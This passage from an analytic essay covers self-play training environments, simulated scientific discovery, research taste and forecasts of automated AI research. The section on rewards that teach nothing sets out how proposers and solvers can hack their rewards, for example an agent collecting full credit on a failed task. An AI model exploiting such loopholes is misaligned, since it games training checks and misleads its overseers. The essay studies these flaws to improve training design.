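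The proposer's reward is highest when the solver gets 30% of the problems right. Shi and colleagues chose a target below 50% because problems the solver already gets right half the time soon become too easy. The solver stops using each environment after a while, and the proposer can then use it as an example for new ones.

The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, each after 100 steps of training.

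| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Fixed set of public mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Fixed set of hand-made environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score rose only slightly, from 72.4 to 74.8, and the model didn't improve on two of the eight benchmarks. Repeating the training several times would help show how much the average varies by chance.

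The comparison with fixed data needs some caution. The models lost more than seven points after practising on ordinary mathematics problems, a drop large enough that something else about the training may have suited them badly. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to saturation, meaning the solver gets nearly all or nearly none of the fixed problems right and has little left to learn from them.

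Records from the Instruct model's training support this explanation. With EvoEnv, the solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the new environments got harder. Over the same period, its accuracy on 50 hand-made environments it had not trained on rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. The model that trained on fixed environments stayed near 72%. A falling training score can therefore be a good sign, as long as a separate test shows improvement.

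### When the majority is wrong

R-Zero has no external verifier. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another copy, the solver, answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer to a question counts as correct, so the "solve rate" in R-Zero's formula is the share of attempts that agree with that answer.

Suppose the question is how many squares of any size there are in a 3 × 3 grid. Out of ten attempts, five answer 9, three give the correct answer, 14, and two give other numbers. R-Zero treats 9 as correct because it is the most common answer. The five attempts that answered 9 get an advantage of +1 and the three that answered 14 get −1, so training makes the correct answer less likely. The proposer also gets the highest possible reward, because exactly half of the attempts gave the answer treated as correct.

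A badly written question can earn the same reward as a difficult one, because the reward doesn't measure why the solver's attempts disagree. Attempts at "What is 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2)?" may split between 16 and 1, depending on how the solver reads the expression.

Huang and colleagues discard questions on which fewer than three or more than seven of ten attempts agree, which removes some bad questions. With this filter, the trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 31.2 on general reasoning tests. Without it, the average was 26.7, about the same as before training. But both of the questions above would pass the filter. VentureBeat reports that the majority answer was right 79% of the time in the first round, and less often as the questions got harder.

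Filtering also takes a lot of computation. R-Zero generates 8,000 questions per round and makes ten attempts at each, for a total of 80,000 attempts before the solver starts to train. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) criticises both this computation and the limits set by hand, and uses a programmed verifier instead.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer when several solvers disagree, instead of when one solver is unsure. This could expose mistakes that a single model makes consistently, but solvers would probably also disagree on ambiguous questions. Computing the answer with a program, as Absolute Zero and EvoEnv do, is more reliable, but it limits training to questions a program can answer.

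### Repetitive tasks

A proposer is rewarded for repeating any type of question that scores well. To discourage this, R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in it. If 40 out of 100 questions are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.4. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score dropped from 49.1 to 45.8.

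EvoEnv compares the code as well as the text, because a puzzle about coins can be the same problem as one about train tickets, and two puzzles with similar stories can pose different problems. When Shi and colleagues removed EvoEnv's novelty bonus, the gain on Qwen3-4B-Thinking shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6.

Starting from ten environments, EvoEnv built 840 new ones in 100 steps. Shi and colleagues sort these into at least 45 types, but 68% of the environments involve number theory, and the model mostly builds what is easy to compute and check.

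*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer between zero and five outside example questions each time, so that some of its questions stay close to the examples and others are unrestricted. The examples make it harder for the proposer to drift into a narrow style of its own, but they also reintroduce some dependence on people.

### Faulty verifiers

A program applies its rules consistently, but the rules can be wrong. For example, the task in an environment might be to find the fewest coins that total 6, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. If the environment's code computes the answer by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits, it gets three coins (4 + 1 + 1), when the right answer is two (3 + 3). The code runs without errors and is correct for many other amounts, so the solver will be marked right on some problems and wrong on others, and the environment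 will look well calibrated.

Such faults are common. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, review 79 environments that had passed all the automatic tests, and it found bugs in 35 of them.

A single review by the small model caught only 12 of the 35 faulty environments. Reviewing each environment three times and rejecting it if any review raised an objection caught about 30, but also rejected five sound ones. About four of the roughly 44 environments that passed were still faulty. These figures measure the small model's agreement with GPT-5.4, a better reviewer that also makes mistakes, rather than the true number of bugs.

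An environment can also be free of bugs and still be a poor copy of what it represents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on checking its diversity, its complexity or how closely it resembles reality. This gap would matter a great deal for a simulated laboratory, though it hardly matters for number puzzles.

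### Rewards that teach nothing

Both the proposer and the solver can hack their rewards. A proposer is rewarded for tasks with a suitable solve rate, but the solver can't always learn from these tasks. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input with pages of arithmetic and outputs a number from 0 to 7. A solver that can't follow the arithmetic will guess, and be right one time in eight on average. With groups of eight attempts, this task would earn an average reward of 0.53 under Absolute Zero's formula, while a task that the solver can work out half of the time would earn 0.50.

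R-Zero's formula would give the guessing task a lower reward, but it would give a coin toss nearly the maximum. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that learn to use image tools, similarly objects that uncertainty shows the solver is confused, but not that solving the problem would make it better at using the tools.

Ideally, the proposer would earn a reward based on how much the solver improves after practising the task, which is close to Schmidhuber's idea of compression progress. Zhao and colleagues define their goal this way too. But measuring the improvement directly would mean training and testing the solver separately for every task, so they use the solve rate as a proxy.

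Solvers can find loopholes as well. In Explorer-Zero, the partial credit for a failed attempt is the share of subtasks completed at any point. As the formula is written, an agent could create the playlist, add the song and share it, then fail the task by deleting something unrelated, and still receive the full reward of 1 because it had completed every subtask. Capping partial credit below 1 would prevent a failed attempt from earning the full reward.

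Developers mostly prevent hacking by limiting what each role can influence. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, the model chooses settings but can't change the scoring. In EvoEnv, the reviews determine whether the solver trains on an environment but don't affect the proposer's reward, so the proposer has no incentive to write code that merely persuades the reviewer. Shi and colleagues also run all the generated code in isolation with time limits, because a program a model writes for its own training could accidentally do damage.

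### Gains that level off

R-Zero improved models quickly and then stopped. The table shows its average scores in mathematics.

| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model ended below its best score. The largest model kept improving the longest. Some of the early gain didn't depend on having a trained proposer. In a separate comparison, training on questions from an untrained proposer gave the 4-billion-parameter model a third of the total improvement and an 8-billion-parameter model two thirds.

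R-Zero also lowered the average scores of all three models that Shi and colleagues tested. Those models had already had much more training than the base models in the table. The method seems to work best on models with a lot of easy improvement left.

The decline is likely caused in part by majority answers getting worse, a problem that a programmed verifier removes. But a model trained with a verifier can still stop improving. With Absolute Zero, a 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on tests similar to its training tasks after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models continued to improve. EvoEnv was still adding new environments when its training ended after 100 steps, so nobody knows when its gains would stop.

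*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the proposer, solver and evaluator in a training loop can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or falls. The loop's own scores won't show this, because all three roles contribute to them. Developers need tests from outside the loop, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming.

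## Could self-made environments teach scientific judgement?

Self-made environments could probably teach a model to choose experiments well and follow up unexpected results. They are less suited to teaching it which problems matter, because whoever builds an environment has usually already chosen the problem. Models trained on simulated science have improved on new simulations of the same kind, but this doesn't establish that they have better judgement in real research.

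### Research as a game with hidden rules

A program that simulates a world contains the law that governs it, so it can check an answer in seconds, even if an agent needed many experiments to find it. Simulation also removes two of the obstacles to learning judgement from real science, because a simulated project takes minutes instead of years and a training program can rerun the same world with different choices.

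Researchers have built many such worlds, mostly to test models. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes several. In DiscoveryWorld, agents carry out whole cycles of discovery in eight topics. BoxingGym scores an experiment by how much information it should provide, and an explanation by whether a second agent can make predictions from it. NewtonBench changes familiar physical laws so that a model can't recite them from memory. In its easiest setting, reasoning models recover 70–100% of the laws, but in the hardest only two models exceed 6%.

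Newer worlds add constraints that real laboratories face. *MaD Physics* (2026) gives the agent a strict measurement budget, and better measurements use up more of it. SciGym, described in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), hides some of the reactions in a biological network and limits how many experiments the agent can run to find them.

Machine learning research doesn't need a simulated world, because its experiments run on computers anyway and produce real results, as on TasteVal.

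### One design, step by step

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has most of the parts a training environment would need. An agent has a fixed number of rounds of experiments to study particles that obey an unfamiliar law. It then submits a short explanation and a program that implements the law. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) reports that the standard setup allows 16 rounds and adds some noise to every reading.

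A simpler world with a planted anomaly could work like this:

1. A program picks a law. For example, the force between two particles might fall with distance to the power 1.5, whereas gravity falls with distance squared.
2. In a third of the worlds, the program adds a real effect that doubles the force beyond a distance of 10. In another third, it adds a fault that makes one of two force meters read double beyond that distance. The remaining worlds contain nothing odd.
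3. The agent gets 16 measurements. For each one it chooses a distance and a meter. Nobody tells it that anything might be wrong.
4. The agent submits a program that predicts the force at any distance.
5. The scoring code compares these predictions with the true force at 100 new distances, half of them beyond 10. The reward is the share of predictions within 5% of the truth.

An agent that finds the exponent but dismisses odd readings scores 100% if the meter was faulty and 50% if the effect was real. An agent that finds the exponent but believes every odd reading gets the opposite scores, so both average 75% in worlds with an odd reading. An agent that repeats the measurement with the other meter can tell the two cases apart and score 100% in both. However, this leaves fewer measurements for finding the exponent, so the agent also has to judge how much checking is worthwhile.

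This design mainly rewards experimental taste. It also rewards noticing discrepancies, but only because half of the test distances lie where the anomaly matters. If they were all below 10, the agent could ignore the anomaly without losing reward, and training would reinforce ignoring it. The design rewards creativity a little, since the agent may have to think of a law it has never seen. But the law is new only to the agent, because the program that picked it already contains it. The design doesn't reward strategic taste at all.

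An agent may also find ways to score well without the intended skill. Lorup therefore runs several scripted programs on 64 trial worlds before accepting a difficulty level. It accepts the level only if a program that reasons almost ideally solves at least 75% of the worlds, the best program that doesn't reason from the evidence solves at most 25%, and programs that use known shortcuts solve at most 35%.

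Another of Lorup's checks shows that worlds that look like discovery tasks may not test how well a model chooses experiments. A program ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and analysed the results almost perfectly. It solved 98–100% of the worlds that required distinguishing reaction mechanisms, but only 2–28% of those that required finding a hidden rule for groups of three numbers. Only the second kind would therefore teach a model much about choosing experiments.

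### With and without a question

Strong models do well in such worlds when they know what to look for. Lorup's environments show the model the goal and the full scoring rule at every turn. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 harder worlds, and the scripted program solved 79. The model struggled mostly with long campaigns in which later questions depend on earlier answers. It solved 8 of 14 campaigns with eight or more stages, while the program solved 13. Lorup examined 32 failures in even longer campaigns and found that in 29 of them the model had left part of its notebook unused.

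The results are very different when nobody gives the model a question. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, telling them to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 versions of the room, one physical law differed from ordinary physics. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did.

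One room shows how curiosity can help. A hidden force drove a red ball north, but pushing any object briefly switched the force off. Astra was preparing a collision test when the red ball started moving by itself. It postponed the test, measured the delay and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

However, Astra's main problem was finding the complete law rather than noticing discrepancies. The experiments supported its report in 41 of 42 runs, but the report contained the complete law in only 8. In one case Astra showed that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance. When the researchers told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, it still found the complete law in only 12 of 42 runs, an increase that could be due to chance. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) likewise found that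 models could interpret the evidence correctly and still fail to recover the exact law.

These results leave room for improvement through training, but they don't measure curiosity alone. The standard was strict, and the judge was another OpenAI model, which might have favoured Astra's way of reporting. In the room with ordinary physics, 13 of 36 reports failed because the models claimed a false anomaly or gave an unsupported explanation, so a training set would need many such rooms.

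### Taste as a small set of habits

Training in simulated worlds is more promising if taste is simple. The essayist Gwern argues in *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* that taste must be simple. Mathematicians choose problems partly by a sense of beauty that they can't fully explain. On Gwern's account, this sense developed over generations as people whose taste led to reusable results attracted more students, who copied it.

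That kind of feedback is rare, noisy and sometimes centuries late, so it can't have taught mathematicians anything very complicated. Mathematicians also train quickly and can do major work when young. Gwern concludes that taste consists of a few broad principles that language models can already follow, and that adjusting a few parameters might be enough to bring it out. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) describes this as learning on two levels. The inner level does research with a given taste, and the outer level adjusts the taste according to how the research went.

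A rough calculation shows why simulation might suit the outer level. In the earlier example, two researchers' projects succeed 30% and 20% of the time, so the outcome of one project provides about 0.01 bits of information about whose taste produced it. If taste took 40 bits to describe (an illustrative figure), learning it at that rate would require about 4,000 projects. No scientist completes that many, but a field can over several generations, and a simulator might run them in a day. This would help only if the lessons from simulated projects also applied to real ones.

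The weakest part of Gwern's argument is the claim that models already have what they need. Evolution may have supplied much of human taste without anyone noticing. Mathematicians also spend years talking to supervisors, which gives them much richer feedback than learning whether a project succeeded. If models needed only a small adjustment, one might expect a good prompt to reveal their taste, but there is little evidence that it does. Asking Opus 5 for its own judgement raised its score on TASTE, though that could have been luck.

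### Surprises that nobody planted

A simulation contains only the surprises that follow from what its maker put in. If someone had simulated the Holmdel antenna in 1963, the simulation would have included radio interference, riveted joints and perhaps pigeons, but not radiation left over from the early universe. An agent trained in it would have learned that excess noise always has an ordinary cause, and might have kept looking for one when it used the real antenna.

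Penzias and Wilson's habits, such as eliminating one source of noise after another, would still have been useful in the simulation. A better simulator could also include effects that no real antenna has, to teach an agent that an excess is sometimes real. The agent could learn how to investigate the real universe this way, though not what the universe contains.

Gwern's comparison with speedrunning shows how easily such training could fail. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, often by exploiting bugs. They have worked ingeniously at this for decades, yet Gwern knows of no resulting breakthrough that mattered to another field. Their tricks depend on details of one game, such as the position of a bug, that don't recur elsewhere. The exponents and thresholds in a simulated world are details of the same kind. To teach habits that carry over, a training program would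 have to vary these details so much that memorising them is useless.

Machine learning experiments don't have this limitation, since they can surprise even the person who designed the task. A training run might fail because of duplicated data, a bug in a library or a property of neural networks that nobody had predicted. But when nobody knows the cause in advance, there is no correct explanation to grade against, so the score can show that the model got around the problem without showing that it understood the cause. A habit that works in machine learning, such as running dozens of quick experiments, may also be useless in a field where one experiment takes a year.

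### Who can build the worlds?

Setting up an environment is a fairly narrow skill for someone who knows the field, but a builder without that knowledge doesn't know what to include. For example, biologists know that cells at the edge of a laboratory plate often grow differently because the outer wells dry out faster. A builder who doesn't know this will make all the wells behave alike, and an agent trained there will learn to trust results from the edge wells. Noticing that an agent is scoring well only because of a quirk in the simulation also takes knowledge of the field. If neither the model nor its developers know a field, they probably couldn't build a curriculum for it.

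The best reply is that a builder only has to understand a puzzle well enough to pose it. Someone reading a textbook can notice that a point doesn't make sense before they can resolve it. A model could turn that point into a task, train on it, and then understand enough to notice the next one. In principle, this could continue indefinitely.

This reply works well when the answers are already known, because a later chapter of the textbook can serve as the answer key. At the edge of a field, only new experiments can settle the puzzle, so the problems of delay and cost return. Even when the answers are known, the process could take an enormous amount of computing, since models need far more practice than people to learn a new skill.

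Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a good new class of environments, so a model would have to do work of that length reliably. He expected models to help people build mediocre environments first, then gradually contribute more.

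Work from 2026 mostly fits this prediction. The models that Shi and colleagues trained wrote hundreds of their own environments, but many that passed the automatic tests still had bugs. In the simulated room, Astra designed new scenes based on mistakes that earlier explorers had made and corrected. Each scene had to pass automatic tests and a review by another agent. No person took part in this cycle, but people had built the physics engine and the framework around it. When Astra explored the three new scenes that the researchers tested, it never discovered the laws in any of them, so these scenes were too hard for training with a simple reward for discovery.

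*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the builder's work by starting from real scientific datasets. A language model fills in templates to propose hypotheses about a dataset. The system then runs a reference analysis for each hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis only if the analysis works and produces findings the system can check. The agent is rewarded for each verified step. If a task requires three analyses and a final submission, each of the four is worth 0.25.

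Real data can contain surprises that nobody planted, but this reward doesn't encourage an agent to pursue them, because a step that matches nothing in the hidden plan earns zero. Some plans include diagnostic checks, but if the plan has none, an agent that notices and investigates a suspicious group of samples gains nothing.

Models on their own also tend to invent a narrow range of tasks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models for 1,000 tasks each and calculated how many distinct kinds these amounted to. The most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, contained the equivalent of about 12 and 11 kinds, compared with 20 in a set of only 175 seed tasks. The best way of giving a model those seed tasks raised the figure to 29.

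Yu and colleagues also surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in fields where a program can check the answer. Simulated science would be another such field, but it wouldn't make self-play work where answers can't be checked. Yang and colleagues add that a generated environment is useful only if it behaves like the field it represents. Checking this for a simulated laboratory requires data from a real one.

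Companies can also have human experts do some of this work. Greenblatt calculated that a billion dollars would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, a budget that would pay for some expert time on each one. These environments wouldn't be self-made, but they could give models good examples to build on.

### Does the training carry over?

Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts at the simulated worlds. On new worlds of the kinds it had practised, the model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it learned to write its actions in the right format. It also improved somewhat on three kinds of world it hadn't practised, but three are too few for a firm conclusion. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, didn't noticeably fall.

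Reinforcement learning in a simulated laboratory produced a much larger gain. In one training run, the same model's success rate on new "replication" worlds rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast commercial model, reached at most 44.6% with the same tools and limits. But on a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the trained model scored 60.5%, while Flash, which was allowed to reason at greater length, scored 84.9%. The training made a small model very good at one kind of task but did not give it the broader ability of a stronger model.

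Xu and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter model outperforms earlier systems on benchmarks of scientific data analysis. This work is closer to real research because it uses real data, but the questions still come with a hypothesis and a checkable answer.

*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) comes closest to training research judgement directly. One model decides what to investigate next and writes instructions for another model to carry out. In the three scientific environments, however, training and testing used the same tasks. Any gains there could come from learning about those tasks, so they wouldn't show better judgement on new ones.

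*Unsatz* (2026) tests whether a discovery in one world helps in another, without further training. Each of nine models received the program it had written to describe a first world, then investigated a second world with the same mechanism. Across 35 such studies, the models solved six of the second worlds with the program and four without it. They had solved only six of the first worlds, so most of the programs they carried over were wrong. The numbers are too small to show much about whether the programs helped.

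None of these studies tested a trained model on an open research question. A useful experiment would train one copy of a model on simulated science and another on ordinary mathematics and coding, with equal computing power. Researchers could then compare the two copies on TasteVal and on data like Zhang and Li's, in which the evidence is reversed. If the first copy did no better, it would have learned little from the simulations beyond how to do well in them.

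### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than strengthen what a model already does. If it can't, even a perfect environment would be of limited use. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the rate to 60%, the model looks far better on its first attempt, but it could already find the solution before training.

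*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given many. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly argues that training mostly keeps a model within the range of solutions it could already produce, and tends to remove more solutions from that range than it adds.

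*ProRL* (2025) disputes this. Its researchers trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model had failed on every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests how both sides could be right. In experiments with controlled training data, reinforcement learning added abilities when tasks were slightly beyond what the model could already do and earlier training had left room to improve. A good proposer tries to find tasks of this difficulty.

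Models may already have most of the ability to notice discrepancies, since Claude Code found far more planted errors when told to check for them. Reinforcement learning could train them to check without being told. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities matters more for creativity, because training can't reinforce an idea that the model never has. A series of gradually harder environments might help a model reach new ideas, but *ProRL* demonstrated this on puzzles with known answers, which is far from changing how scientists in a field think.

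### Daydreaming as practice

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern also proposes a way to generate ideas that nobody asked for. He notes that people sometimes have ideas while thinking about nothing in particular, whereas a language model works only when prompted. A daydreaming model would repeatedly pick two random items from its memory and look for a connection between them. A second model would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results would go back into memory, where they could be combined with other items, and would eventually serve as training data for other models.

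Gwern suggests that this might multiply costs by up to 20. Choosing pairs at random helps by forcing the model away from the subjects it usually chooses. But the resulting ideas are combinations, which models already propose much more often than researchers do. Random pairing offers no obvious way to find a puzzling result or question an assumption.

The proposal also depends on a very reliable critic. A memory of 10,000 items contains about 50 million pairs. If one pair in 100,000 leads to a valuable idea, there are about 500 valuable ideas. A critic that accepts all of them but also 1% of the rest would accept about 500,000 worthless ideas, so only about one in 1,000 accepted ideas would be valuable. Training on the accepted ideas would mostly teach a model to produce ideas that the critic accepts.

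Current AI critics are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could distract from quality. The models averaged 36% to 54% accuracy without written criteria and 64% to 84% with them. Experiments would make a better filter where they are quick to run. In machine learning, a daydreaming system could turn each promising connection into a prediction and spend an hour of processor time testing it. Ideas that passed would be supported by a measured result, but the filter would miss any idea whose value takes longer to show.

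### Problems that matter outside the game

A proposer that chooses what to practise already uses a kind of taste. *AI systems with research taste* (2025) asks how to design a system to find questions whose checkable answers would be most useful for training, and suggests that this may be much harder than learning to solve problems well. Developers could measure success by training a model on the chosen questions and testing it on separate ones. This would reward questions for how much they help train a model, which may have little to do with how useful they are to science.

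An environment could reward something closer to strategic taste by letting the agent choose what to study. Suppose a world contains ten unknown laws and the agent has time to investigate three. It then faces 50 engineering tasks, each depending on one or more of the laws. An agent that studies the most widely used laws will complete more tasks. Over many such worlds, it could learn to prefer results that other work depends on. This preference is part of choosing problems well and is close to what Gwern thinks mathematicians select for.

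But the maker of the world still decides which tasks come later. In Gwern's account, mathematics avoids this circularity because outsiders judge it from time to time. Other mathematicians lose interest in a school whose results nobody uses, and over longer periods funders and governments stop paying for work that never proves useful. Testing some of a training loop's chosen problems in real laboratories could provide the same kind of correction, but only at the speed of real research. John Bolton ranked the 21 cm measurement first because of what astronomers wanted to know in 1963, which even a perfect simulation of the antenna wouldn't have included.

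## How long might it take?

The best model already matches experts at choosing machine learning experiments, at least when the problem is fixed and scores come back quickly. Nobody can estimate well when models will match experts at choosing problems, because nobody has measured a trend to extend. Most published forecasts cover broader questions, such as when AI research or intellectual work in general will be automated, and their dates range from 2028 to about 2050.

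### What the forecasts are about

Someone who forecasts "automated research" could mean any of the milestones below, and progress towards one may be weak evidence about another.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 | Is there a trend to extend? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching experts at choosing experiments on a fixed problem | Reached on TasteVal's machine learning tasks | Yes, but the fast part covers less than ten months |
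| Matching experts at choosing problems | The best model agreed with researchers on 60% of TASTE's pairs | No, newer models did no better than older ones |
| Improving at both without new human data | Models build environments for puzzles and simulated science, often with bugs | No |

Models could match experts at choosing research problems years before anyone knows they have. If a model picked excellent problems in 2028, researchers might not see where they led until well into the 2030s. Forecasting this milestone therefore partly means forecasting when people will accept indirect evidence.

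### How taste enters a forecast

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a detailed forecast that gives research taste a role of its own. The project is a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. Their computer model has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, until it could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company.
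2. Its research taste improves until it matches the top human researcher.
3. It continues to improve itself without human researchers, possibly as far as superintelligence, which means being much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

Coding ability determines how fast a company can implement experiments, and taste multiplies how much it gains from each one. Suppose the company has enough processors for 100 experiments a month, and ten of those experiments lead to an improvement. Once the processors are always busy, faster coding no longer helps. Taste that is twice as good produces 20 improvements from the same 100 experiments, as many as the company would get by doubling its processors.

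Better taste also helps to build the next AI system, which may have better taste again. Working against this, ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. With coding and processors held fixed, the balance is roughly

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = growth in research needed / growth in taste

where each doubling is of the speed-up that AI gives to research. Suppose the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last. If taste has become 1.5 times as good in the meantime, it takes 2 / 1.5, or 1.33 times as long. If taste has become 2.5 times as good, it takes only 0.8 times as long. When each doubling is faster than the last, the forecasters call it a "taste-only singularity", though physical limits would eventually stop it.

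In their median case in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. They were very unsure about this, and in 38% of their simulations the doublings got faster. If the first doubling takes a year, for example, five doublings take 7.4 years when each is 20% longer than the last, but 2.8 years when each is 30% shorter.

The forecasters had no direct measurement of how fast research taste improves, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less for the speed of this later phase than for its start.

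### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's estimate with TasteVal's measurement and ran 10,000 simulations. The forecasting model relates taste to general capability rather than to time, so they first compared each AI model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index.

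| | Kokotajlo's estimate, August 2026 | TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% interval around 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it includes Kokotajlo's original figure. With the value at the slow end, superintelligence would arrive slightly later than he had estimated.

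They also had to assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve as fast as the part they did. This is the hardest assumption to accept, because the forecasting model's "taste" includes setting research directions. Opus 5 was about ten times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on TasteVal but no better at predicting researchers' preferences on TASTE. If overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental and strategic taste, and strategic taste isn't improving, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed before anyone had run TasteVal.

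The trend might not carry over to the largest experiments either. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes, and a run uses one processor at a time. A leading company runs many experiments at once on far more hardware. A 2x compute multiplier on TasteVal means reaching the same score in half the time, which may not be the same as needing half as many processors. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel experiments may well be growing faster, in which case their estimate is too cautious.

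The forecasters changed their estimates little after early results from TasteVal. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project reports that Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's own scale, an increase of about 10%. Kokotajlo kept his already higher estimate of 3. Replacing his 8 points with 4.6 is a change of over 70%.

### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

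In *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) use research spending to examine how much each gain in AI capability must increase research effort for progress to sustain itself. As Jaffe and Sherburn summarise it, each extra point on the Epoch index has to add 0.154 to the logarithm of research effort, an increase of about 17%. From the speed-ups that researchers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI was adding about 0.09 per point, or 9%, which was not yet enough for progress to sustain itself.

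They left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn added it. A doubling every 4.6 points raises the effective amount of experimental compute by

ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point

on the same logarithmic scale. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, this is enough for a self-sustaining loop under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions about how much researcher quality matters. If a third of spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Better taste could therefore strengthen the loop a great deal, but mainly in a laboratory that had already automated almost everything else.

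### How much depends on the doubling time

Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.3x on TasteVal. Reaching 10x requires log₂(10 / 2.3) ≈ 2.1 more doublings. How long that takes depends almost entirely on which trend continues.

| Doubling time | Months from 2.3x to 10x | Date, counting from Opus 5.5's release in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (fast end of the interval) | 4 | January 2027 |
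| 3.0 months (trend since December 2025) | 6 | April 2027 |
| 5.0 months (slow end of the interval) | 11 | August 2027 |
| 14 months (trend before December 2025) | 30 | March 2029 |

The starting point matters less. If Opus 5.5's true multiplier is 1.15x, the bottom of its interval, the three-month trend reaches 10x in nine months instead of six.

The next few models should help settle which trend is right. By April 2027, the leading model would reach 10x on the fast trend and about 3.2x on the old trend. Progress could slow before then if tuning and adapting known methods stop being enough, or speed up if companies start training models directly for experimental taste.

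Even 10x wouldn't make results ten times as good. Final scores on the same tasks have doubled every 14.6 months, and at that rate they would rise from Opus 5.5's 1.14 to only about 1.5 by April 2027. Models are also improving slowly at predicting experiment results. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models would close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction only by October 2030.

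### What the laboratories report

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would still work under human supervision, and OpenAI's staff currently set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the company could meet its target with a system that had little strategic taste.

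The intern isn't very reliable either. On 18 November OpenAI published an update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that estimates how often agents succeed by themselves. From March to October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

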